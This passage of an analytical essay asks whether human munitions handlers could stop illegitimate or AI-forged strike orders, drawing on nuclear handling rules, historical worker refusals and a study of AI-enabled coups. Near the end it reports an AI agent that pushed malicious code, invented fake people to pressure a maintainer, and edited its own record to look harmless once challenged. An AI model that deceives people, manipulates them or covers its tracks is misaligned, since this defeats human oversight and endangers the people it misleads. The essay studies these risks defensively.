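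The Defense Science Board recommended restoring a form on which each person who received a nuclear-capable missile would confirm its serial number and sign. The Air Force still used such a form for intercontinental missile warheads, but had dropped it for bomber weapons because these moved "only on base for exercises". The Board also recommended requiring the wing commander's approval for any movement outside the storage area. The signatures and serial numbers establish which weapon has moved. Only the commander's approval could also test whether the order is genuine, because a commander can telephone headquarters to check.

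Exercises make a false order harder to recognise. American bomber wings regularly practise what the Air Force calls generation, in which crews prepare aircraft as they would for nuclear war. The wing at Barksdale was supposed to prepare at least 40 bombers this way twice a year. These exercises involved real nuclear weapons, since Raaberg reports that the B-52 crew had never been near one except on these occasions. The exercises test whether handlers could do the work in a war, so the handlers fetch the same weapons, follow the same checklists and work to the same deadlines as they would in its first hours.

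The clearest difference comes when the bomber takes off. The Minot flight was the first known flight of a nuclear-armed bomber over the United States without special high-level permission in nearly 40 years. Handlers who knew that an aircraft carried live warheads would have reason for alarm if it began to taxi, but by then they would have finished their own work.

Barksdale had neglected its exercises, with about 60 bomber sorties over three years when the rules called for almost 200. That may have made an order to load nuclear weapons more surprising, but it also left people less practised at the checks. It is hard to say which effect matters more. An illegitimate order would be harder to notice with conventional bombs, because crews load them so often. American bombs carry a yellow band if they contain high explosive and a blue one if they are inert, so a loader knows which kind he has.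 But air forces also train with live bombs, so he can't tell from a yellow band whether an attack is planned.

### Workers who refused

On 17 July 1944, an ammunition explosion at Port Chicago, a US Navy depot in California, killed 320 people. About two-thirds of them were Black sailors whom the Navy had assigned to load ships. Three weeks later the Navy ordered the survivors and others to start loading at a nearby depot, and 258 refused.

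These men objected to the danger of the work. They knew what the cargo was and that it was going to the war against Japan, which they did not oppose. But the Navy had given them little training in handling explosives, and officers had made crews compete to load the most. After an admiral warned them that mutiny in wartime could carry the death penalty, 208 said they would obey. The Navy court-martialled them anyway and took three months' pay from each. It convicted the other 50 of mutiny and sentenced them to as much as 15 years in prison, though it released most of them in early 1946. It did not clear the men until July 2024.

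The Navy kept shipping ammunition to the Pacific because it had other people to load it. The case is strong evidence against the fourth premise. The sailors had seen what could go wrong and had a stronger personal reason to refuse than most handlers ever will, but four in five gave in when the Navy threatened them.

Civilian workers in Scotland did much better. In March 1974 Bob Fulton, an inspector at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, found a Chilean air force jet engine there. Six months earlier, during the coup that brought General Augusto Pinochet to power, Chilean pilots had bombed the presidential palace from Hawker Hunter jets with engines of this type. Fulton refused to work on the engine. His colleagues supported him, and their union kept four engines at the factory.

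The workers knew from the paperwork whose engines these were, and from the news what the aircraft had done. They risked dismissal, but union backing seems to have protected their jobs. The engines stood outside in crates for about four years, and the Scottish weather had probably damaged them by the time somebody took them away one night in 1978. Overhauling an engine contributes much less directly to a strike than loading a bomb does, and the air force could keep flying with its other engines. Still, a small group of skilled workers delayed military equipment for years because the company could not easily replace them or move the work elsewhere.

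In June 2025 dockworkers at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, refused to load a container of parts for machine-gun ammunition belts onto a ship bound for Israel. Journalists had reported what was in it. The ship sailed without the container. In September, after dockworkers in the Italian port of Ravenna raised the alarm, the local authorities turned away two lorries carrying explosives also bound for Israel. Neither group appears to have suffered anything like the punishments of 1944. Both kept a cargo off a particular ship, but the cargo could still reach its destination if the supplier tried another port or sent it by air.

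Dockworkers' unions in several Mediterranean countries held a joint day of strikes and protests against arms shipments on 6 February 2026. The action covered military cargo in general, so workers did not have to identify a suspicious container. But the unions announced it beforehand and it lasted a day, so a shipper could plan around it.

The Scottish and dockside refusals depended on information from outside the workplace. The workers had a destination on a label, a news report or both, and time to discuss it. A bomb loader on an air base usually has a list of weapons and a deadline, and an order to hang a bomb on an aircraft doesn't look criminal in itself. The loader also cannot lawfully go on strike, and American military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so anyone who disobeys risks being wrong.

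All of these people were also refusing genuine instructions from their employers or commanders. Their refusals show that workers can act on conscience when they know what they are helping to do, but provide almost no evidence that workers could detect a forged order. A loader with no moral objection to an attack might have no reason to check whether the order was real.

### Dependence on soldiers as a check on power

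Forethought's study of coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a different kind of illegitimate order, one from a person who wants to seize power. They argue that even dictators need other people to fight, govern and produce things, so someone who plans a coup has to persuade soldiers to take part. In established democracies soldiers usually refuse, partly because they are loyal to the constitution and partly because each expects the others to be loyal too.

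Automation could remove this need. The paper describes a government that buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Nobody would have to intend a coup when the government bought them. The paper also considers machines secretly loyal to somebody outside the chain of command, hackers who break into an automated army, and a small group that secretly builds a private force.

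Munitions handlers are among the people whom a leader now needs, although the study contains little about them. If robots fought but people still armed them, the leader would need the cooperation of the armourers as well as the programmers. This check would be stronger against a coup than against a single strike. A coup is public, often takes place in the country's own capital, and requires forces to remain obedient for days or weeks. A handler would see the news and could stop work before the next delivery, whereas a handler loading weapons for a single air strike may finish before there is any news.

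The argument assumes AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can do any manual job. The study cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. For handling munitions, the robots' lack of strength and reliability is a more immediate obstacle than their cost. A leader could get round this obstacle by using weapons that people had already loaded, or by keeping a small group of loyal loaders.

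This argument requires only that soldiers' cooperation be uncertain. It is therefore compatible with the common objection that soldiers are not a dependable check because they have carried out nearly all the coups in history, though the objection is a fair warning against romanticising them. In August 1991 the commanders of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed. However, those commanders knew what the target was and who was inside, and a crew loading a bomber would not.

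Forethought suggests that machines could provide some of the resistance that people provide now. It recommends that governments build military AI that refuses to help with a coup, buy it from several suppliers, and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. It acknowledges that commanders may dislike machines that can decide an order is illegal. A robotic munitions loader that could refuse orders would share some of a human loader's weaknesses, because it would also need information about what the bomb was for. It would not help if the hostile software controlled the loader.

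### Persuading or deceiving the people who remain

An AI that needed human handlers might try to talk them into helping, and AI systems are now very good at changing people's minds in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed the position in a text chat, and then rated their agreement again.

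AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

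Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is only slightly reassuring, because it still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

Agreeing with a policy or giving to charity is very different from helping to arm a bomber. Unlike a load crew, the participants had no superior to consult and no rule to break. Load crews also normally act on a work order without debating it. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade a suspicious sergeant to carry on, though they do give him some reason not to settle his doubts in a long text conversation with whoever sent the order.

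In most cases persuasion might not be necessary. The assistant section head at Minot had a direct warning from someone who knew the missiles, but a short phone call and a whiteboard were enough for him to set it aside. The people who reassured him believed what they said.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an actual attempt by an AI system to deceive someone. In a test of hacking skills in July, the institute gave AI agents open access to the internet and switched off some of their safety filters. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people online to press the project's maintainer, the volunteer or employee who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

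In that case a real person resisted a real attempt at deception, so it is useful evidence for the third and fourth premises. But AISI warns that in several of the episodes it reviewed, the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, under conditions that differ from public use of these systems. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

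The maintainer was much better placed than a munitions handler to notice a problem or refuse. He could see what the code would do by reading it, whereas a bomb looks the same whoever ordered it. He could also take his time, and the project would carry on as before if he did nothing. A handler who does nothing is disobeying an order while colleagues wait and an aircraft is due to leave. The people who pressed the maintainer were strangers with no authority over him, but a false military order would appear to come from someone the handler is trained to obey.

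When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A suspicious handler who checked the computer record might find that it had been edited too. Phoning a known officer on a line the software did not control would be a better test. The call would take only a few minutes, so an air force could require one for every unexpected order to load live weapons without much delay to a legitimate attack.
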